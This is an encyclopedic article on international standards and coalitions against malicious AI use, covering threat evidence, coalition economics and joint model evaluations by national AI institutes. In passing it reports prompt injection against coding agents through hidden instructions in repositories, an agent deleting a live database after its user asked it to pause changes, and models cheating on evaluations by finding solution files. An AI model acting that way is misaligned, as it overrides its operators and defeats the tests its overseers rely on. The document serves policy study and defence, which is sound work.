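# International coordination on standards for defending against malicious AI use

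## What malicious use of AI is and why defence against it crosses borders

Malicious use of artificial intelligence, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. People use language models to write code that breaks into company networks, image generators to make sexual pictures of real children, and cloned voices to trick relatives into sending money. Most of these systems are general-purpose, so the model that drafts a phishing email can also draft ordinary business letters. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies are responding with shared test methods, laws, access rules and warning systems. One country can rarely make these work alone, because an attacker may live in one country, use a model from a second and rob someone in a third. Much of the policy debate is about how much a group of countries can achieve while others, including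 some of the largest AI producers, stay outside it.

### Telling misuse from accidents

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence up to December 2025 and had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes the same distinction, separating malicious use from malfunctions. Malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing a court case to "loss of control", where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

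The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a malfunction from July 2025. An agent, meaning a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live database after its user had asked it to pause code changes. It went against its operator's wishes, but nobody meant any harm. The *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) prepared for the United Nations cites a finding that attackers got popular coding agents to carry out harmful commands by hiding instructions in documentation and code repositories, with a success rate as high as 84%. These agents also went against their operators' wishes, but this is malicious use because someone outside intended it.

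Malicious use is easy to define by intent, but intent is hard to judge from a conversation with a model. Suppose a security researcher asks a model to find a flaw in a popular program and write code that exploits it, to convince the vendor that the flaw matters. A thief would type the same request. Russian-speaking hackers whom Google exposed in November 2026 had their AI agents compare code from before and after a security fix, identify the weakness and build an attack on it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Defenders do much the same to check their own systems. Google also found several groups abusing open-source kits for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

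The researcher's request is not misuse, because the researcher wants to fix the problem. The developer's filter, however, receives only the request. Bengio and colleagues warn that a filter that refuses too much hampers defenders, while attackers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unobserved. Developers therefore try to infer intent from who the user is, whether the system's owner has consented, and what else the account has been doing.

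If an intelligence service uses a model to sabotage a foreign power company, the act is deliberate and harmful, so it falls under the definition of malicious use. But the government that ordered it will call it national defence, and its own law may well permit it. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "misuse" is a political concept, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. Their examples include US export controls on AI chips, which Washington introduced in October 2022 partly to stop what it considers Chinese misuse in surveillance. The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, calls military uses important but leaves them out of its assessment. Governments with offensive cyber units can agree on stopping fraudsters far more easily than on restraining themselves, so a standard that many of them will sign is likely to deal mostly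 with criminals and terrorists.

### The kinds of harm and the evidence for them

The most recent evidence of malicious AI use comes from cyberattacks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. In November Google described the Russian-speaking hackers' campaign, against French media, education and entertainment websites, as the first to find and exploit flaws without human involvement. On 24 November Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks of this kind in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later its director said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Two of the successful attacks hit critical infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption, and the attackers remain unknown, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted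 Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. It grades 146 as confirmed and warns that it counts only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. It also classes 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own, which is hard to reconcile with Google's "first" and suggests that people define autonomy differently.

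The evidence on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes from tests rather than attacks. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. The risk depends on uplift, the help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what they could get without it. One recent study found substantial uplift over internet access alone on harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier studies found little or none, but they used small samples and weaker models. Researchers use stand-ins because a realistic trial, though the most informative test, could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Chemical weapons have had less testing than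 biological ones.

Evidence of terrorists using AI consists of little more than individual cases. In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in an attack that the FBI called terrorism. US prosecutors later stated in court papers that the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat application. This establishes that he used AI, but not that it made him more capable of carrying out the attack, since instructions for such bombs circulated long before chatbots.

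Fraud is common but badly counted. Bengio and colleagues point out that embarrassed victims, including companies, often keep quiet. In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News article *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers imitate senior US officials with AI-generated voices. In one experiment, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

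The figures for sexual abuse imagery are closer to population estimates. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, and the UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made fake intimate images of them. The charity's figure is a minimum because it counts only files its analysts examined, while the other two depend on what people disclose.

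Influence operations are easy to find, but their effects are hard to measure. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform took it down after complaints, and Connolly won. In a laboratory study, talking to an AI system moved people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. The two big scientific reviews differ on how serious the problem is outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call real-world manipulation documented but not yet widespread, while the UN panel writes of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. The Irish case fits the first description better, but one failed video is weak evidence.

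### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell split misuse into steps, which they call the Misuse Chain, to show where a defence can act. An attacker first needs an AI model and whatever else the plan requires. The attacker then uses them, causing harm by some route, such as a picture spreading through a social network. After that, others can respond to the offender and the victim. In a shorter essay, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they apply the chain to a pornographic deepfake. A developer can stop its image generator from producing sexual pictures and decline to release the model for download. A social media company can recognise the picture and block it. Courts can punish the person who made it.

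Defenders have more ways to intervene at the first step after an attacker uses a model than at the model itself. Somebody who designs a toxin with AI still has to make it. The export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their precursors rather than knowledge about them, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. An influence campaign needs accounts that look real. At later steps, network operators can close the security holes that attackers use. Britain's cyber agency found that the AI-assisted attacks it has seen since September 2026 exploit old weaknesses, such as passwords left in shared code and login checks that nobody switched on.

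Intervening early can block legitimate use as well as misuse. A model that refuses to write about violence, for example, also refuses novelists. In general, the closer a measure is to the capability itself, the more legitimate use it blocks, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They prefer later measures where those suffice, but accept limits on capability where the harm is severe, later measures are weak, or the limit can be narrow. An engineered pathogen meets the first two conditions, since an epidemic would do severe harm and could not be taken down like online content. Deepfakes can also meet the second. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that viewers recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

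Opinion has nonetheless shifted towards the later steps. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the research priorities from an expert meeting in Singapore. They raised "societal resilience" to a main heading because the growth in incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

### Four things called standards

People in this field use "standard" for documents with very different force.

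| Kind | What it settles | Who writes it | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test method | How to measure something, such as a model's skill at exploiting software flaws | Researchers, government AI institutes, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | No penalty, but others cannot compare or rely on the result |
| Process standard for companies | The steps a developer takes to find and manage risks | Standards bodies, government agencies, the companies themselves | Perhaps a lost certificate, contract or reputation |
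| Legal duty | What a developer or user must or must not do | Legislatures and regulators | Fines, orders or prosecution, as far as that law reaches |
| Political commitment | What governments or companies promise one another | Ministers, diplomats, company heads | Criticism, and no court to go to |

CyberGym is a test method for measuring whether a model can produce inputs that trigger known flaws in real software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is a process standard with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025 are also process standards, but each company can rewrite its own. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI safety summit in 2023, is a political commitment.

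A voluntary test method acquires the force of law when a law requires adequate testing and leaves a standards body to define "adequate". Without such a link to the law, a good method may go unused. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers lacked the incentive to adopt them.

### One attack in four countries

In a hypothetical case, a thief wants patient records from a hospital abroad, to sell or hold for ransom. The thief uses an AI model from a developer in a second foreign country and runs the attack on servers in a third.

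Suppose a thief opens an account with a foreign AI developer and uses its model to steal from a hospital. The developer can check the thief's identity, refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close the account, and its own government can require it to do all this. The hospital's government can do so only if its laws cover foreign companies that sell there and the developer wants to keep selling there. If the thief downloaded an open-weight model instead, the developer would have no account to monitor or close.

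Next the thief needs machines to attack from, which may be rented or stolen. In a real case that Google investigated, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, assembled a team of AI agents there and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The hosting company can shut such a server down, and police in the host country can seize it and preserve its records, usually with a court order. Police in the hospital's country have no power there and must ask for help, and formal requests for evidence between countries commonly take months.

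The hospital's staff can disconnect machines, reset passwords and repair the flaw, and the national cyber agency can help and alert other hospitals in the country, all without a foreign government's consent. But alerting hospitals abroad requires a counterpart there, and often there is none. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

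Only the police where the thief lives can make the arrest. Somebody must first identify the thief, which the Swiss authorities had not managed to do for any of their five attacks, and the thief's government must then be willing to act. If it refuses, prosecutors in the hospital's country can file charges and their government can impose sanctions, and both can wait for the thief to travel to a more cooperative country.

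Suppose instead that the developer had closed the account on the first day. The thief might have given up, or might have opened another account with a developer in a fifth country, whose government requires no such checks, and carried on that afternoon. The more often attackers switch developers rather than give up, the less the other countries gain by acting without the fifth.

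## When a group of countries can protect itself without the rest

A country that stays outside a group can undo some of the group's defences while barely affecting other defences. If the fifth country in the hospital example runs no checks on its AI users, closing accounts in the other four becomes much less useful, but the hospital's new login system works as well as before. Economists developed a theory of such differences for problems like flood defence, contagious disease and climate change.

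### Sum, weakest link and best shot

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, and nobody can exclude those who did nothing to provide it. Each person or country is therefore tempted to let others provide it, which economists call free-riding.

The strength of the temptation to free-ride depends on how contributions combine. In the standard case they add up, so a tonne of emissions cut by any country lowers the total by a tonne. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the lowest contributor provides. If ten villages share a dike and one neglects its section, water comes in there however high the other nine build theirs. With a best-shot good, only the highest contribution counts. Once one laboratory has developed a vaccine, a second laboratory's success adds little.

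Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three kinds of public good. Theory predicts the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A village that neglects its dike gets flooded along with its neighbours, so it has a reason to maintain it, whereas a laboratory can wait for another to develop a vaccine. A best-shot good may still be provided despite this incentive to wait. Suppose a repair costs 10 and is worth 12 to each of ten countries. Any one of them would pay for it alone. If it is worth only 8 to each, none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 80 from it, so they have to agree on how to split the cost.

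Repairing shared software is close to a best-shot good. Programs all over the world rely on the same free components, so once one team fixes a flaw, everyone can have the fix and a second one adds nothing. One rich government or company can pay for this without anyone else's consent. But every organization that uses the software, such as a hospital, still has to install the fix. Publishing it can hurt those that don't, since attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

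Safeguards on equally capable models are close to a weakest-link good, because a determined attacker turned away by developers in four countries can go to one in a fifth. If the fifth country's models are a year behind, the other four gain a year to prepare. How long this lead lasts in practice depends largely on how fast open-weight models catch up. Some attackers will also give up rather than switch, so safeguards in four countries prevent some attacks even if the fifth has none.

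Hardening a country's own hospitals is hardly a public good, because most of the benefit goes to the country that pays. It needs no treaty, and countries outside the group cannot undo it. Police work and incident reports are closer to the standard case, in which the total benefit is the sum of what each country contributes. Each arrest stops an offender and others learn from each report, so a country that stays out reduces the total by roughly its own share.

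### How large a coalition holds together

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries would stay in an agreement that no court can enforce when each country's contribution adds to the total. Each country that acts provides a benefit of *b* to every country that doesn't act and *d* to every country that does, including itself. Acting has a cost of *c*. If *z* countries act, a country that doesn't act receives *bz*, and one that does receives *dz* − *c*. In the simplest case, *b* and *d* are equal. Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, and the others choose alone. Barrett assumes that signatories always keep their word, so the only problem left is getting countries to sign.

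In a hypothetical group of ten equal countries, each country that acts gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. No country would act alone, because it would give up 10 to receive 3. If all ten act, each gives up 10 and receives 30, for a net gain of 20 each and 200 in total.

If three countries acted together, each would contribute 10 and receive 9, a net loss. With four, each would receive 12, so four is the smallest coalition whose members gain. It is also the largest that no member would gain by leaving. A fifth member would receive 15 and contribute 10, for a net gain of 5, but it would get 12 by staying out and contributing nothing. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by acting and would stop, so the leaver's net gain would fall from 2 to 0. In general, the size of the coalition is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, here 10/3.

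With four countries acting, the total gain is 80 instead of 200. The four members get 2 each and the six outsiders get 12 each, so each country would rather stay out, as long as enough others join. Barrett notes that if countries choose one after another, the first six will refuse and the last four will have to sign. Many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries have ratified them. In this model, that minimum would be four. Most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, so Barrett suspects that this requirement usually serves to coordinate countries rather than to deter free-riding.

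The coalition also shrinks as each act becomes more valuable. If each act is worth 6 instead of 3, all ten countries together could gain 500, but only two will sign, and the total gain is 100. If each act is worth 1.1, all ten sign and stay, but the total gain is only 10. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that the agreement requires little of them.

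A weakest-link good changes the incentives. Suppose each country gets the benefit of 30 only if all ten act. A country that drops out then saves 10 and loses 30, so a country that values the benefit has no reason to leave once all ten have joined. But if one government doesn't value the benefit and chooses not to act, the other nine get nothing.

### Leakage

Most measures against malicious AI use fall between these cases, because part of the harm they block moves to models, services or countries outside the coalition. This share is called leakage. Barrett describes the same problem with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where a ban among signatories would achieve little if production moved to countries that had not signed.

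In the model, leakage lowers what each act is worth. The cost of acting stays at 10.

| Share that leaks | Worth of each act to each country | Smallest coalition that gains | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 5 | 62.5 | 125 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.9 | none | 0 | a loss of 10 |

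At 50% leakage, six countries would each put in 10 and get back 9, so it takes seven to make acting worthwhile. At 70%, even ten countries acting together would get back only 9 each, so none should act. Until leakage gets that high, the coalition grows as the measure becomes less effective because, as Barrett explains, when each country's action is worth less, a group needs more members to break even and each member is harder to do without.

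The table assumes that harm leaks somewhere outside all ten countries, such as to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If it leaks instead to the countries among the ten that haven't signed, each new signature reduces the leakage, and the last countries to join add far more than the first.

A small coalition can expect more from measures that protect its own targets than from measures that deny attackers a tool they can get elsewhere. If better security at a hospital in the coalition drives attackers to a hospital abroad, the first hospital is still safer. If a developer refuses to help the attackers and they switch to a foreign model, they may still attack the first hospital.

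### What the simple model leaves out

Barrett finds the same limit when governments deal with each other year after year and can retaliate against cheating. Suppose all ten countries are cooperating, each gaining 20, and one cheats. To punish it, the other nine must stop acting for a while, during which the cheat makes amends by acting alone. Each of the nine gets 3 during the punishment but would get 20 by forgiving the cheat and resuming at once, so they will forgive, and the cheat knows it. With only four countries, punishing brings 3 and forgiving brings 2, so the threat is credible. With five, it no longer is. Economists have since built models in which larger coalitions survive, for example because a defection would delay a better agreement for years.

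Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fifth country loses 7 by joining the four, but its act is worth 3 to each of them, or 12 in all. They could compensate it in full and still get 3.25 each instead of 2. But the remaining outsiders would then get 15 each, so any founder might prefer to leave and wait for an offer of its own. Payments work best where the founders are firmly committed, or where they care much more about the problem than the countries they pay do.

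Countries also differ in how much they contribute to a problem and how much they gain from solving it. In climate policy, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that it would help to negotiate with only the twenty or so largest emitters instead of every UN member. Only a few countries produce the most capable AI models, so an agreement on safeguards could start with even fewer countries. That would make the negotiation simpler, but any one of them could then wreck the agreement by staying out. A country with a very large stake may act without any agreement. Barrett found that industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one.

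The harm may also affect only some countries. A gang that runs scams in Portuguese does little harm in Finland, so Finland gains little when Brazil arrests its members. A government that uses or shelters hackers may even lose when defences improve. Such a government doesn't want the coalition's work done, so it isn't free-riding, and reasoning about shared benefits doesn't apply to it.

Finally, Barrett's model covers only benefits that nobody can withhold. A coalition can reserve some benefits for its members, such as early warnings or early access to a powerful defensive model. It can also penalize countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade sanctions. Either tactic can make joining the better choice for the fifth country.

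### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some harms may have a threshold, a level of effort that is just enough to prevent disaster. Knowing the threshold can help greatly, because each country then sees that its own share is necessary. In a later paper on climate treaties, Barrett wrote that under such conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

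When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that their potential loss was between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none avoided the disaster. Groups contributed about 151 chips on average when they knew both the threshold and the loss, and about 77 when only the threshold was uncertain.

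If the threshold is 150 and the other nine have given 15 chips each, a student who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, giving one more expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student. The chip also pays the student €0.05 regardless of the threshold, but it costs €1.

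By the same calculation, giving the full amount makes sense for a student only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made themselves entirely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group avoided it.

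Later experiments found a less regular pattern. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) used a very similar game with 580 students in Vienna to compare goods that add up with weakest-link goods, where every member had to reach the threshold individually. For goods that add up, uncertainty lowered the average chance of success only from 60% to 50%, a drop that could easily be random variation. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges, unlike those in Magdeburg, who had also played five practice rounds and so had time to learn how strangers behave. The paper does not establish for certain what caused the difference.

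For weakest-link goods, however, success fell from 90% to 15% when the threshold was uncertain, although average contributions hardly changed. Only 5% of students gave nothing and 17% gave fewer than 15 chips, but nobody else could make up for them. When the threshold was known, pledges raised success from 30% to 90%. Free-riding may be weakest for such goods, as Harrison and Hirshleifer found, but a group can also fail because one member misjudges what the others will do.

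In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a game in which groups of five tried to contribute enough to reach a threshold. The game lasted ten rounds, so players could see who was contributing. When the threshold was modest, uncertainty about it reduced the share of groups that reached it from 100% to 80%, just short of statistical significance. When the threshold was high, the share fell from 64% to 28%. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that the threshold was higher than they had thought, with a much narrower range for where it lay. They contributed more after the warning, but were not significantly more likely to reach the higher threshold than groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start.

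Mengesha (2026) applies such results to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, arguing that developers and governments will invest too little in shared precautions while they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports this claim only for uncertainty about the location. Before they cooperate, governments may need to agree on roughly what it takes to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, but they don't need to agree on how terrible one would be.

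The comparison with AI is weak for fraud and most hacking, which have no obvious threshold because each additional attack does some additional harm. The plain coalition model fits them better. A threshold is more plausible for biological weapons, since a model might let a novice succeed once it reaches some level of capability. But even there, the games differ from the real situation, because the players were equals with a few euros at stake, and no one could inspect, reward or punish anyone. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to match tokens to real climate targets, and matching them to model safeguards would be harder.

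The finding about weakest-link goods probably carries over to AI best, because it depends less on exact payoffs. If every developer of a capable model must reach an adequate standard and nobody knows what is adequate, one low guess is enough to make the effort fail. Shared testing can narrow the disagreement over what is adequate. But the Magdeburg students needed to know the threshold to within about 5%, and studies still conflict on whether AI helps novices with biology at all.

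### Four tests for going international

Bengio and colleagues point out that international agreements take years to negotiate, limit what governments can do at home and leave less room to try different rules. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes four tests for whether an issue warrants an international agreement despite these drawbacks.

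The first test is whether harm crosses borders, as it does when a model built in one country is used to rob a hospital in another. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to avoid strict rules. *AI regulation*, an article on how governments and technology companies respond to each other, models a regulated company as choosing between adapting its product and trying to escape the rule, depending on how badly the rule hurts its business. The third is uneven capacity. Many governments lack the staff and computers to examine an advanced model, and could use the findings of governments that have them. The fourth is interoperability, or whether different national standards are compatible. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for common technical protocols, gives the example of a system that counts as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its maker faces duplicate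 assessments.

Dennis and colleagues applied the tests to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international action in model evaluation, incident monitoring, content provenance, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction. These findings concern where states have reason to act together. How many states must take part is a separate question, and the number differs among the areas with strong benefits.

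Model evaluation has a best-shot part and a weakest-link part. One institute can develop a good test of hacking skill that everyone can use. Acting on the result is harder, because when a developer in one country has to hold back a model, a rival elsewhere may release an equally capable one.

Incident monitoring suits a partial group much better. When a bank in one member country reports a new kind of attack, banks in the others can look for it the same day, whether or not the attacker's home country takes part. Two countries are enough to start, though more members mean more reports, and a common format lets members compare them.

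Content provenance means attaching a record of origin and edits to a picture or recording. The record is useful only if cameras, image generators and websites in different countries can all read it, which is the main reason for a common standard. Because a forger can still choose a generator that attaches no record, a coalition's standard will do more to help an honest photographer prove that a picture is real than to expose a fake.

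## How national institutes test models together

Several governments have set up national AI institutes to develop tests that others can reuse, and to run them on the most advanced models. An institute can publish its results, warn ministers and tell a developer about a weak safeguard, but most cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix the safeguard or postpone a release.

### Who the institutes are

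The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, measures what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Like UK AISI, CAISI is therefore not a regulator. But many of the leading developers are American, and the US government wants to review their new models before anyone abroad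 does.

The European AI Office has more power than the British and American institutes. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can demand information and access that the other two have to request.

Smaller institutes specialise or borrow expertise. Singapore's institute has worked on how to test a complete system, such as a chatbot with a company's own tools and filters, rather than the model alone. For a joint exercise in 2025, Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and three private or non-profit research groups, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia ran its hacking tests on open-source models, which it could test without anyone's permission.

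### The Network and its change of name

In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany also signed and might have joined the resulting network, but Kenya took the last place. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three topics for the network: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

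In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), of the regulatory news service MLex, saw a draft document that called the removal of "safety" from the name a "re-focus". NIST made a similar change in 2026, when it renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and shifted the group towards innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

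At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. Its successor says it aims to strengthen the science of evaluation so that people can trust and adopt AI. The successor's 2026 guidance no longer covers the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes.

The change was smaller than it looks, because the members had already run three joint exercises, mostly on test methods. The new name probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025. NIST wants CAISI's work in the Network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The other members can share a method for measuring hacking skill with a government that has those aims, but they would find it harder to agree with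 it on which results should stop a release.

### How a misuse evaluation works

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal with little training to steal patient records. Its staff first write a threat model, which describes the attacker, the target and the steps in between. If the criminal can buy a stolen password cheaply, the hard part comes after the login, so the test should start inside the hospital's network. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members have not settled whether every evaluation needs a threat model, since some only measure general ability. Misuse evaluations are difficult to do without one, because a high score on hacking puzzles tells evaluators little unless they know which real attack those skills would make easier.

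The staff then choose tasks that represent the hard steps. *Best Practice*, which the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026, warns of two common faults in tests. A test is saturated when all the best models score so high that it no longer shows which is better. It is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model may be remembering answers instead of solving the problems. Keeping some questions private reduces the risk of contamination.

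The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can really do. A model may do much worse on its default settings than it does after a user has rewritten the instructions several times, given it better tools and let it reason for longer. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 65% figure is right for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but if the first failure sets off an alarm, the chance of success is closer to 10%.

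Testers can also overdo elicitation by fitting the instructions too closely to the particular test questions. The Network therefore recommends that testers look closely at two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the tasks to adjust their settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

Institutes testing a model together must also decide whether to switch off its safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures what someone could do after getting past them, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could get from the model. An institute needs both results to judge the risk of misuse, and a reader who has only one needs to know whether the safeguards were on.

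Some tasks are easy to grade because the outcome is clear, such as whether the model reached a patient database. Judging whether an answer contains usable laboratory instructions takes an expert, or a second model whose judgments someone has to compare with human ones. Staff also read the records of what the model did, since models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

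The staff repeat each task and report how uncertain the result is. One success in ten attempts shows that a model can do the task, but by a standard calculation its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Finally, the institute decides what to publish. Others can check a result only if they know how the testers got it, but detailed questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and published questions tend to end up in training data. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Canada's institute, which recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive CBRN and hacking datasets and tricks for getting past safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the most worrying results unless their own government has an institute that can see the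 withheld material.

### The joint exercises

The Network ran its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. Members learned from them that small changes in method can change results a great deal, so two institutes could test the same model and disagree just because they had set it up differently.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from every member except the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking.

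Singapore's group had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six members translated the material and checked results in their own languages. A single institute would have struggled to find staff who could judge whether an agent had handled a fraud request safely in both Kiswahili and Korean.

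Two models, one open-weight and one closed, acted as the agents, and two others acted as judges. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, although their English results were worse in some categories. In its best language, the safer agent behaved safely in about 57% of tasks, compared with about 35% for the other agent in its own best language. The best pass rates in an earlier exercise based on conversation were around 99%.

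The exercises used different models and topics, so giving models tools may not explain the whole difference. The organisers also deliberately used a simple set-up with few guardrails. Still, such a large gap is a reason not to assume that a model that refuses to discuss a fraud will also refuse to carry one out.

One judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the first judge's disagreements were lenient, a true pass rate of 40% would appear as 63%. An institute that relied on that judge alone could then wrongly report that a model usually behaves safely.

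For the hacking part, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of hacking puzzles. They all began with the same settings, which allowed ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt. Each then varied a different setting. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because one model stopped early and the other continued without making much more progress. More capable models might use the extra tokens better.

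The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. Because the exercise covered only two models and few variations, it provided little evidence about hacking risk in general and was more useful to its members as a check on their own equipment.

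### What the July 2026 guidance leaves out

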